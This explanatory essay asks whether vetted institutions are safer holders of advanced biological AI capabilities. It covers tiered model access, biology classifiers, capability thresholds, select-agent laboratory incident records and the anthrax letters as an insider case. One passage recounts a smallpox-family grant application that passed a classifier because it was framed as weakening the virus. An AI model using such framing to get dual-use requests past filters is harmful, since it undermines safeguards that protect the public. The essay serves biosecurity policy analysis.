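# Whether credentialed institutions are safer recipients of dangerous biological AI capabilities

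## What restricted access to biological AI assumes

Restricted access to biological AI means reserving a model's strongest help with biology for organisations that its developer has vetted. By late 2026, both Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did this. A drug company that passes the checks can put virology questions to a top model with looser safeguards, while a member of the public who asks the same questions may get answers only from a weaker model. This is a form of tiered access, in which users get different levels of a model's capability depending on who they are and what they have shown about themselves.

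Restricting access to biological AI assumes that a university, a company or a government laboratory is a safer recipient of a dangerous capability than an individual whom nobody has checked. This is an empirical claim, even if it sounds obvious, and laboratories that have held dangerous pathogens for decades offer a way to test it.

### Why developers block questions about biology

Developers fear that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the other means available to them. A fact found in any textbook gives no uplift, however sinister it looks, but repeated help with a failing experiment might give a lot, even if each answer seemed unremarkable on its own. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company's Claude Fable 5 model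 could give a malicious user significant uplift, which it explains as capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

Harmful questions in biology often look the same as useful ones, which makes them harder to block. Anthropic gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In both cases, someone making a medicine and someone making a poison could need the same answer to the same question. Such knowledge is usually called dual-use.

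Anthropic filters requests to Fable 5 with a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects protected topics. When it detects one, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained it to let through more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and in the company's tests biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their work. Although better filtering can distinguish patients from virologists, it can't distinguish between virologists who ask the same thing.

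One of five cases described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a customer of an unauthorised reseller who had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how the smallpox family of viruses disables the immune system. The request was hard to judge because the findings would be equally useful for weakening such a virus and for keeping it dangerous. The classifier let the application pass because it was explicitly about weakening the virus. Anthropic concluded from cases of this kind that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

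The cases support only half of that conclusion. They are good evidence that the text of a request does not reveal the intent behind it, but no evidence that the name of an institution does. The people involved were working scientists, several of them on state-supported research, though none had come in through a vetting programme. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that it remained unknown whether anyone meant the work for weapons. In one case, the involvement of a military research institute added to the company's suspicion. An affiliation can therefore raise suspicion as well as lower it, so a developer that relies on affiliations needs a way to tell which ones to trust.

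### How tiered access works

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Life-science groups apply to Anthropic, which reviews their applications and gives those it approves more permissive biology safeguards. By default, Anthropic retains Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

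OpenAI has a separate model for the life sciences, GPT‑Rosalind. It opened the model to qualified business customers in the United States in April 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and extended access to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The company judges applicants on the benefit of their research, their internal governance and their security.

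Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access to an AI system should be narrower and more conditional the more the system can do and the more harm could follow. Such a scheme works only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, where it can monitor how people use the model, slow them down or cut them off. Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. Toh and Jain do not claim that tiers eliminate misuse, and they would like public bodies to run the tiers. At present the companies write and apply their own rules, and a report from the Belfer Center at Harvard describes the safeguards on leading models as "mostly voluntary".

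### Where the leading models stand

Developers decide how tightly to restrict a model partly by comparing its capabilities with thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

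In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, notes that the verdict depended heavily on labour-intensive tests run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

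OpenAI's comparable level is called High, and a model reaches it when it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In its 2025 safety documentation for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated the product as High as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. The next level up is Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, but made no such announcement for biology. Google DeepMind has added "tracked" levels to its own scheme, at which it starts assessing and reducing a risk before a model reaches one of the scheme's critical levels, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

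The difficulty of vetting depends on the kind of threshold. A beginner with no laboratory is easy to turn away, but a well-resourced team seeking expert help looks much like a legitimate institute on paper and may actually be one.

Specialists disagree about which actors should cause more concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that more than 100 national security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology saw the chief threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives reasons to consider more capable actors as well. It argues that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and are still limited by their lack of expertise and practical skill (controlled trials of uplift have given mixed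 results). Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement there could matter more.

A credentialed institution is an organisation that a government or an AI company has registered, licensed or vetted as a legitimate user. Such institutions tend to have trained staff and working equipment, and may also have the relevant organisms. Vetting is meant to give the capability to the people best able to act on it, but they are also the people best able to cause harm with it, which complicates the case for vetting.

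### The assumption, and the three claims inside it

Restricted access assumes that a person who uses a given capability inside a credentialed institution will, on average, cause less harm by any route than an unvetted individual who uses the same capability. This assumption combines separate claims about misuse, accidents and leaks, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

The misuse claim is that people in institutions use the capability to do deliberate harm less often than other people would. The obvious threat to this claim is the insider, who does harm with access that an institution legitimately gave them. Chan and colleagues single out insiders because insiders can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards built into the model less effective. A second threat is an institution whose leadership wants a weapon. Checking its employees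 individually would not help, since each might be doing exactly what the job requires.

Good character offers little protection against accidents, because nobody intends them. Restricting access to established institutions therefore also assumes that work done with a model's help leads to fewer harmful accidents there than elsewhere. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a reason to believe this. GovAI expects AI to increase the volume and speed of biological work and to draw in under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who mean well but lack safety training. Established institutions have that training, but they also do far more of the dangerous work and so have more opportunities for accidents. A fair comparison has to account for how much hazardous work each group does.

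Finally, restricted access assumes that a capability given to an institution stays there. It leaks when a colleague borrows a login, when a thief steals one, or when a departing scientist takes a folder of saved answers to the next job. The capability can then reach someone unvetted even if nobody at the institution misuses it. AI companies face the same danger with their own models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a security standard that adds protection against insiders as well as well-resourced outside groups.

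Biologists already distinguish biosafety, the prevention of accidental exposure and escape, from biosecurity, the prevention of theft, diversion and deliberate misuse. GovAI points out that the two overlap in practice. For example, restricting who may enter the room where a laboratory keeps its pathogens makes theft harder and also keeps untrained people away from them. But GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent and usually lower in consequence, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. A single count of incidents would therefore consist mostly of accidents and could reveal almost nothing about misuse. GovAI also wants developers to require biosafety certification, or some equivalent assurance, before they grant access to models with high-risk biological capabilities, which makes sense only if an honest organisation can still be careless.

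Laboratories organise much of their biosafety by containment level, from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) to BSL-4, with stricter precautions at each level. BSL-1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory, with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 covers agents of moderate hazard. At BSL-3, staff handle agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and the building controls the direction of airflow. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, often ones without a vaccine or treatment, and staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets. The level describes a laboratory's rooms, equipment and procedures, not the intentions of the people who work there.

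### Three ways vetting could lower risk

Suppose that vetted users do turn out to cause less harm. The reason would still matter, because different reasons support different policies. For misuse, a simple expression separates them:

expected successful misuse per year = N × a × s

N is the number of users, a is the average number of attempts each user makes in a year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone stops it. Vetting could reduce any of the three, and invented cases make it easy to see the effect of each reduction separately.

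*Selection* lowers *a*. Suppose a company has 100 places to fill, finds that one applicant invented an employer, and gives that place to the next person in line. The company still has 100 users and doesn't monitor them, but a safer person holds the account.

*Supervision* lowers s. This time the company admits everybody who applies, without checks, but it stores their questions and has staff review the alarming ones. A user who starts planning an attack loses access before getting far. The users are the same people, in the same number, as they would have been without the monitoring. (Some of them may also think better of trying, in which case a falls too.)

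*Reduction* lowers N, the number of people with access. If 100,000 people want access and the company gives accounts to 1,000 of them by lottery, with no checks or monitoring, expected misuse falls by 99%. This happens even though account holders are, on average, as dangerous as the people who lost the draw.

Restricted access could reduce risk by limiting the number of users, supervising them, or selecting safer ones. If most of the safety came from limiting numbers, a lottery could provide most of that benefit without credentials, and the benefit would shrink with every new customer the company approved. If it came from supervision, a company could offer the same terms to an independent researcher whom it could monitor just as closely. Only selection depends on a credential distinguishing safer applicants from more dangerous ones, though an institution may also provide supervision that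 an AI company cannot, such as colleagues who notice odd behaviour. Counting customers can also understate the number of users, because one institution may bring several hundred people with it, and the developer may have looked closely at very few of them.

### Why the evidence comes from pathogens

A direct test would compare misuse by vetted and unvetted users of the same models, but there is almost no public record of misuse by vetted users. The programmes are young, and outsiders cannot see the companies' logs. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons. The five cases it then described involved people outside its vetted programmes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and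 empirical data". A few months without known misuse would show little, since serious misuse is rare in any group.

Restricted access to pathogens has a much longer history. The US Federal Select Agent Program registers organisations that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law lists as a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The FBI runs a records check on each person who applies for access, and the organisations report thefts, losses and releases. AI companies are now trying to build something similar, and the Program already has decades of results. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also uses history in this way. It aims to turn AI capability tests into estimates of risk by drawing on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

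The main limit of the analogy is that a pathogen is a physical object and model access is digital. A thief has to reach a freezer, carry a sample out and keep it alive to steal a pathogen, but may need only a password to take over a model account, and the rightful user may not notice. Leaks of AI access could therefore be much more common than leaks of pathogens. But AI access may be easier to supervise. Nobody records every movement at a laboratory bench, whereas a company that hosts a model can store every question and answer. It can also close an account immediately, though it cannot take back answers already given.

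Model access also cannot infect anyone, so causing harm takes a further, physical step. Chan and colleagues identify DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to a chosen sequence, as the point where a digital design becomes a molecule. The pathogen record is therefore most relevant to the claim about accidents, because a scientist who follows a model's advice still works at the same kind of bench, with the same organisms, as one who follows a textbook. The record is a fair guide to misuse, since it shows how people behave after an institution has checked them and trusted them with something lethal. It is a poor guide to leakage, which depends heavily on how easily a pathogen or access to a model can be passed on.

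## The record of laboratories registered to hold dangerous agents

The Federal Select Agent Program has published figures on thefts, losses and releases for every year since 2015. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the program together. The CDC covers agents that threaten people, and APHIS covers those that threaten animals and plants. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax.

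### How the Program vets an organisation

An organisation that wants to hold a select agent must apply to the Federal Select Agent Program. According to the Program's annual report for 2024, the application form must list the agents the organisation wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and where they will do it. The Program reviews the form, then inspects the site to check the answers. If the organisation meets all the requirements, it becomes a registered entity and receives a certificate for the agents and work it described, which it must typically renew at least every three years. One of the seven applications that the Program approved in 2024 dated from 2019, a much longer wait than an AI company's customers would accept.

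The controls continue after registration. A registered entity needs permission to add an agent, open a new room or change a project's aims, and the Program approved 960 such amendments in 2024. The Program must also approve each transfer of an agent to another laboratory. A few kinds of experiment, such as some that make an agent resistant to drugs, need separate approval. The Program refused both requests it received for these in 2023 and granted both it received in 2024. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the Program can suspend or revoke a registration or refer an entity to investigators who can seek fines.

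Most of this is supervision rather than selection. The Program approves particular work in particular rooms, whereas a company that approves a customer's access to an AI model may know only roughly what the customer's staff will ask it.

### What the FBI check looks for

The FBI runs a security risk assessment on each applicant. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person" under federal law. The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2019 lists the grounds, which include a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The law also excludes fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and anyone who has been declared mentally incompetent by a court or committed to a mental institution.

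The remaining grounds cover citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, and anyone who acts for such a government or for a terrorist organisation. A person can also lose access if a federal agency reasonably suspects them of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent group or of being a foreign agent.

All of these grounds depend on existing records. The check does not assess intent, so somebody with a clean record who plans to misuse an agent will pass it. Somebody who forms such a plan after approval will keep their access unless the plan leaves a trace that an agency or employer notices. An approval lasts three years. The Program describes an electronic records check, although the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists "federal background investigations"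 among the Program's requirements, a phrase that might suggest interviews with neighbours and former employers.

The FBI identified 18 restricted persons in 2024, and the Program refused them access. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one had been found mentally incompetent by a court. All four who appealed lost. That year the Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, or about 234 for each refusal. There were between 10 and 30 refusals a year from 2015 to 2023.

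None of the 2024 refusals were based on links to terrorism. One of the 27 final refusals in 2019 involved a citizen of a country on the terrorism list, but citizenship is weak evidence of a plot. The refusals therefore do little to show that the check has kept out would-be attackers. It could still do so in ways the figures don't record, because people who expect to fail may never apply and employers may turn them away first. But 99.6% of those checked pass, so any selection happens mostly before the FBI check.

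The rules are stricter for Tier 1 agents, the ones that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. These agents include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered entities were allowed to hold at least one Tier 1 agent. Since a revision of the federal regulations in 2012, these entities have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Staff need a way to report concerns about themselves or a colleague, and the site needs extra layers of physical security. The suitability assessment comes closest to examining what a person might do with an agent, but the employer carries it out, so its quality depends on the employer's willingness to doubt its own scientists.

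### Ten years of thefts, losses and releases

At the end of 2024, universities and colleges made up 36% of the 230 registered entities. State and local government laboratories made up 29%, and the rest were companies, federal laboratories and non-profit organisations. All the registered entities together had 8,902 people with approved access. The Program carried out 196 inspections that year. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one entity to investigators over its inventory and records.

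The Program received no reports of theft and nine reports of loss, meaning that an entity could not account for some material. One entity later recovered what it had lost, and the Program attributed the other eight cases to record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. All nine reports went to the FBI, as did five other matters: two discoveries of agents that were in the wrong place or not listed in the inventory, a trespasser who did not reach the registered area, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email.

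Releases were far more common, with 273 reports. A release can be an escape from the laboratory or any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a problem with protective equipment. In 42 cases the Program agreed with the laboratory that there was little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 involved exposure, and laboratories provided health services, such as monitoring or preventive antibiotics, to 945 people. Nobody fell ill, and no agent spread outside a laboratory.

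The earlier years look much the same. The table below draws on the Program's reports and summaries for 2016 to 2024. The 2015 figures come partly from *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016), an article on the medical news site Healio. The entity counts for 2020 and 2021 are calculated from other counts in the reports. The last two columns include incidents at unregistered laboratories, which also have to report them.

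| Year | Registered entities | Inspections | Thefts | Losses | Incidents with possible or actual exposure | Workers made ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 216 | 0 | 12 | 199 | 0 |
| 2016 | 276 | 181 | 0 | 8 | 177 | 0 |
| 2017 | 263 | 169 | 0 | 9 | 199 | 0 |
| 2018 | 253 | 206 | 0 | 8 | 185 | 0 |
| 2019 | 247 | 189 | 0 | 13 | 195 | 0 |
| 2020 | 244 | 149 | 0 | 13 | 134 | 1 |
| 2021 | 233 | 206 | 0 | 8 | 150 | 0 |
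| 2022 | 234 | 197 | 0 | 6 | 143 | 0 |
| 2023 | 226 | 197 | 0 | 8 | 169 | 1 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 0 | 9 | 231 | 0 |

Over the decade, registered laboratories reported a total of no thefts, 94 losses and 1,782 incidents with possible or actual exposure, after which two people fell ill. This is a good record for work with some of the most lethal organisms known, but ten years without a reported theft does not rule out a low rate of theft.

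The inspection column makes oversight look steadier than it was. During the pandemic, the Program did much of its inspecting remotely, by reading documents and interviewing staff. Remote inspectors could not physically check what was in a laboratory's freezers. Only 43 of the 149 inspections in 2020 and 19 of the 206 in 2021 took place entirely on site.

The number of registered entities fell by about a fifth over the decade, and approved transfers of agents between laboratories halved, from 463 to 231. Fewer sites and fewer shipments mean fewer opportunities for something to go wrong, whoever is doing the work. But the number of people with access was 8,434 in 2018 and nearly 500 higher in 2024.

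The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) says it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 and two notices of problems that needed immediate action. A 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn limited its operations.

### Registered and unregistered laboratories

The annual reports appear to offer a test of whether credentials make people safer. In 2024, unregistered entities sent 190 of the 273 release reports (70%), and registered entities sent the other 83. Unregistered entities gave health services to 876 people (93% of the total), compared with 69 for registered entities. The difference was in the same direction in every year from 2019.

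| Year | Release reports, registered | Release reports, unregistered | People given health services, registered | People given health services, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92 | 127 | 166 | 910 |
| 2020 | 69 | 89 | 68 | 415 |
| 2021 | 71 | 106 | 52 | 524 |
| 2022 | 63 | 107 | 61 | 534 |
| 2023 | 87 | 128 | 52 | 712 |
| 2024 | 83 | 190 | 69 | 876 |

The pattern was similar in 2018, the year before the table begins. Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at U.S. Labs* reproduces part of a report that gives 66 release reports from registered entities and 127 from unregistered ones that year.

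This does not show that vetted scientists outperform unvetted ones, because the unregistered laboratories are mostly clinical and diagnostic ones that encountered a select agent by accident. Suppose a hospital technician works on a feverish patient's blood sample at an open bench, as technicians do with thousands of samples that contain no select agent. A few days later, the sample tests positive for tularemia, a rare infection caused by a select agent. By then several colleagues have been in the room, and all of them may need monitoring or antibiotics. The hospital had no reason to register because it had not planned to hold a select agent. Once it knows, it must register, transfer the sample to a registered entity or destroy it.

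In 2019, the most common cause of releases at registered entities was a failure or problem with protective equipment. At unregistered laboratories, the most common cause was handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, as one would expect of people who did not know what they were handling.

The two illnesses also differed from typical laboratory accidents. Both workers belonged to unregistered organisations. One caught Q fever in 2020 through contact with infected animals at work, and the other caught tularemia in 2023 from a cut while examining a dead animal in the wild. Both recovered, and neither infected anyone else.

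The number of release reports from unregistered laboratories also depends on how often select agents turn up in samples. Laboratories reported 1,270 identifications of select agents to CDC in 2019 and 813 in 2020, and release reports from unregistered laboratories fell from 127 to 89. Between 2023 and 2024, identifications rose from 1,031 to 1,391, and release reports from unregistered laboratories rose from 128 to 190. The two counts don't always move together (in 2022 identifications fell and releases did not), but a year with more infected patients and animals tends to produce more releases, even if technicians are just as careful.

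A fair comparison between registered and unregistered laboratories would need rates. In 2024, 69 people at registered entities were given health services and 8,902 had access, which gives a rough rate of about 8 in every 1,000. Nobody can calculate the same rate for unregistered laboratories, because nobody knows how many of their staff handled a select agent without exposure, or handled one that no test identified. Identification reports don't provide that number, since a sample may pass through two or three laboratories before one of them identifies the organism.

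The number of people affected per incident is more informative. In 2024, incidents with exposure at registered entities led to health services for an average of 1.7 people each, against 4.6 at unregistered laboratories. Staff at a registered entity know which agent they are handling, so they can keep bystanders out of the room and work inside a biosafety cabinet. This is decent evidence that preparation limits the damage from an accident, which bears on the claim that accidents do less harm in established institutions. But the difference has little to do with who passed an FBI check. Unregistered hospital laboratories are also licensed institutions with trained staff, and the comparison includes no unvetted individuals working alone.

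The 2024 report's figures on health services are inconsistent. The Program says that 224 releases led to health services, but it splits the people who received them between 41 registered and 190 unregistered entities, which adds up to 231. That is the number of releases that involved exposure, including seven after which nobody needed health services. The 2023 report has the same inconsistency, with 44 and 125 adding up to the 169 exposures rather than the 156 cases in which laboratories provided services. Whoever compiled the figures probably counted every exposure by mistake.

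If so, subtraction gives a breakdown that is missing from the reports. All 190 reports from unregistered laboratories in 2024 involved an exposure, and all 42 reports with little or no risk came from registered entities, making up half of those entities' reports. In 2023, by the same reasoning, registered entities filed 43 of the 46 low-risk reports. Registered entities seem to report near misses that an unregistered laboratory would not report, or might not even recognise. Comparing the two groups by number of reports therefore makes registered entities look worse than they are.

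### The claim that no laboratory worker has died

The 2024 report says that since the Program began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died, and there are no reported cases of illness or death among the general public, "due to work with select agents and toxins in regulated laboratories". For workers, the claim covers only deaths, so it allows for staff who caught an infection and survived. Auditors have described infections among laboratory staff that went unreported at the time. The 2003 start date also excludes the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

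The final words of the claim matter most, because they exclude deaths from organisms that the rules do not cover. Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died in September 2009 from plague he had caught in his own laboratory, where he studied a weakened strain of the bacterium. According to CDC's 2011 account, nobody knew of an earlier laboratory infection or death from this strain, and the government had exempted it from the select agent rules. After his death, doctors found that he had hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder that overloads the body with iron, and investigators suspected that the disorder had made the weakened strain dangerous to him. Other researchers in the same building were working with a fully virulent strain, which the rules did cover.

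The Program's claim is still literally true despite this case. Someone judging whether the Program's controls work where they apply can reasonably leave the death out, and might note that the regulated laboratory in the building had no such death. But the death should count in judging whether a respected university is a safe place for dangerous biology. Deciding who gets AI access is closer to the second question, since a vetted customer will use a model for all of its work, not only the part that involves listed agents.

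The case also shows how much depends on which agents regulators decide to cover. Laboratories can ask the Program to exempt a weakened strain or a less potent toxin. In 2020 it approved ten such requests and refused one. Experts make these judgements and sometimes revise them. In 2022 the Program withdrew exemptions for two strains of African swine fever virus, which infects pigs.

The list of agents also changes. A rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would remove three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock, and a revised list took effect in January 2025. Those three species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 identifications reported to CDC in 2024. Removing them would lower the number of reportable incidents even if no laboratory became safer.

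### What self-reporting can hide

Nearly all of these figures come from laboratories that noticed a problem and reported it to the government, and early reports suggest that the totals depend heavily on how consistently laboratories do so. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins* covers February 2003 to the end of 2006 and counts 74 reports that involved select agents. Of these, 28 were possible losses, which leaves at most 46 thefts and releases, or about 12 a year. From 2015 to 2018, the Program received between 193 and 237 reports of releases alone each year. Laboratories probably learned what they had to report and began doing so, since accidents are unlikely to have become 16 times more common. This implies that the early figures missed most incidents. The current figures could also be missing many, but the reports alone can't show how many.

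Some laboratories hold select agents without knowing it. Between 2019 and 2024 the Program reported 46 discoveries to the FBI of select agents that were outside registered space or, in the later years, missing from an entity's inventory. Seventeen of these were in 2022. A laboratory cannot report the loss of a vial it does not know it has, so the theft of any of these agents could have gone unnoticed. Inaccurate records of inventory, training or access were also among inspectors' most common findings in every year from 2018 to 2021.

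Unregistered sites are even harder to observe. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, the rule proposed in 2024 to close a gap in the existing rules would require anyone who finds a select agent not covered by a registration to report it immediately.

Honest reporting can also get a laboratory into trouble. In 2021 the Program suspended an entity over repeated inventory discrepancies that had led to reports of loss, and in 2018 it referred another to investigators for repeated losses. Regulators can hardly ignore such losses, but a manager who hears of these cases has a reason to search again, or quietly correct the inventory, before reporting a loss. Inspectors or colleagues may expose the concealment, but colleagues rarely use the official route. The two confidential hotlines for safety and security concerns have received no more than five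 reports a year since 2015.

When a laboratory does report an incident, the first explanation usually comes from the laboratory itself. Most accounts of losses are mundane. In 2021, for example, an entity lost track of an infected mouse, and the most likely explanation was that its cage mates had eaten it. The FBI provides outside scrutiny by reviewing losses, and it has generally found no sign of a crime. In 2023, however, it considered seven of the 16 security matters from the Program for criminal investigation, and the annual report does not give the outcome.

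The official explanations can also conflict. The Program's annual report for 2020 attributes nine losses to differences between the amount in a vial and the amount on record, and three to other record-keeping errors, including samples that staff had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. In a report to Congress on the same year, which Judicial Watch obtained through a freedom of information request, the Federal Select Agent Program (2022) attributed nine of the 13 losses to samples destroyed by mistake and four to accounting errors. Both explanations are innocent, and the same case may fit more than one description, but the difference matters to an investigator because a missing quantity could still exist somewhere.

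Self-reporting is least reliable for theft. Laboratories usually know when they have had a spill, and exposed workers have strong reasons to report it. Thieves have strong reasons to hide what they did, and a theft that nobody recognises will be recorded as a loss at best. Inventories help most with toxins, which laboratories can measure by quantity, and less with living microbes, which multiply, so a full set of vials does not prove that nobody has taken any. Because break-ins are hard to miss, the absence of recorded thefts is good evidence that outsiders have not been stealing from registered laboratories. It is much weaker evidence that employees with authorised access have not done so.

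## The 2001 anthrax letters and other harm by insiders

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died, 17 others fell ill, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The FBI spent seven years looking for the sender and concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court has tested the evidence against him.

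If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, vetting failed seriously. He had worked since 1980 at USAMRIID, a secure government institute, and other anthrax researchers regarded him as one of the best in the country. Vetting was looser then than it is today, because the FBI records check for people who handle select agents did not yet exist. The letters are still the main reason to worry about insiders, but their value as evidence about vetting depends on whether Ivins sent them.

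### The evidence against Ivins

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the government's case, which starts with genetic evidence. All five people who died had the Ames strain of anthrax. Scientists had isolated it in Texas in 1981 and sent it to USAMRIID, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it since. By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of Ames spores, labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained.

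That narrowed the search to people who could have reached the flask or the samples Ivins had sent from it to other laboratories. Investigators interviewed them, checked their alibis and read their laboratory notebooks, and said that this ruled out everyone except Ivins. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends just before each set of letters went out, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a good reason for it. He also had a possible motive. Critics were blaming the anthrax vaccine for illnesses among Gulf War veterans, and the vaccine programme to which he had given his career was close to failing until the attacks revived it.

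The flask and the late nights are the core of the case, and much of the remaining evidence concerns odd behaviour. Ivins gave investigators questionable samples from his flask, and he once e-mailed himself 12 reasons why his two best friends were probably guilty. He had been obsessed with a sorority since college, and the sender used a mailbox in Princeton, about three hours' drive from his home, outside a building that housed one of its chapters. The mailbox is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because a man with so many obsessions might well match some detail of the crime by chance.

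### How strong the attribution is

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science behind the investigation. The review's main criticism, published in February 2011 and quoted by the Associated Press (2011), was that the link between the letters and the flask was "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but the science alone could not prove their origin. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone. The review committee was not asked to assess the behavioural evidence or the traditional detective work, so it took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

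Another of the committee's findings may weaken the government's case more. The committee could reach no significant conclusion about the sender's skills, because it was uncertain how the sender had prepared the spores. But investigators had ruled people out partly for lack of skill, which is a weak reason if nobody knows how much skill the preparation took. At one outside laboratory, for example, 42 people had access to the room that held material from the flask. According to the Department of Justice, 37 of them worked full shifts on both 17 and 18 September, when the first letters went out, which left no time for a 16-hour round trip to the mailbox. Of the other five, one was on leave and four were animal handlers whom investigators considered incapable of making the powder. The animal handlers probably had nothing to do with the letters, because flight records showed that none of the 42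 had flown east on those days.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the genetic tests in *Anthrax* (2014). GAO found that the FBI's four contractors had generally verified and validated their tests. But the FBI had given them no common framework, so each developed its tests differently, and one skipped verification, a key step in determining whether a test meets its user's needs. GAO criticised the FBI's rigour but did not find that any particular result was wrong.

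People who doubt that Ivins did it start from these gaps. ProPublica called the case largely circumstantial and reported that the FBI had to rule out as many as 419 people who could have had access to the flask or spores that Ivins had shared. Emptywheel's blog post *GAO Analysis Highlights Lab Samples Excluded in Sloppy FBI Anthrax Investigation* criticises the FBI for excluding some laboratory samples and argues that Ivins was very unlikely to have produced all of the material on his own.

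The FBI had earlier pursued the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID in the late 1990s. Its interest in him became widely known in August 2002. He had had access to the Ames strain, seemed to know how an attack by post might work, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. All of this had innocent explanations. The antibiotic was for a persistent infection, and people in biodefence often write attack scenarios for training. The genetic work eventually cleared him, because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

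Ivins is still the most likely sender, given the flask, his unexplained nights in the laboratory and the absence of a better candidate. But the evidence that the anthrax came from a credentialed institution is stronger than the evidence that Ivins sent it. The anthrax was Ames, a laboratory strain. If Ivins was innocent, the doubters' arguments point to someone else with access to his spores or to a better-equipped laboratory. The FBI also investigated a possible link to al-Qaeda, and tried without success to grow anthrax from swabs.

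### What the Army knew, or could have known

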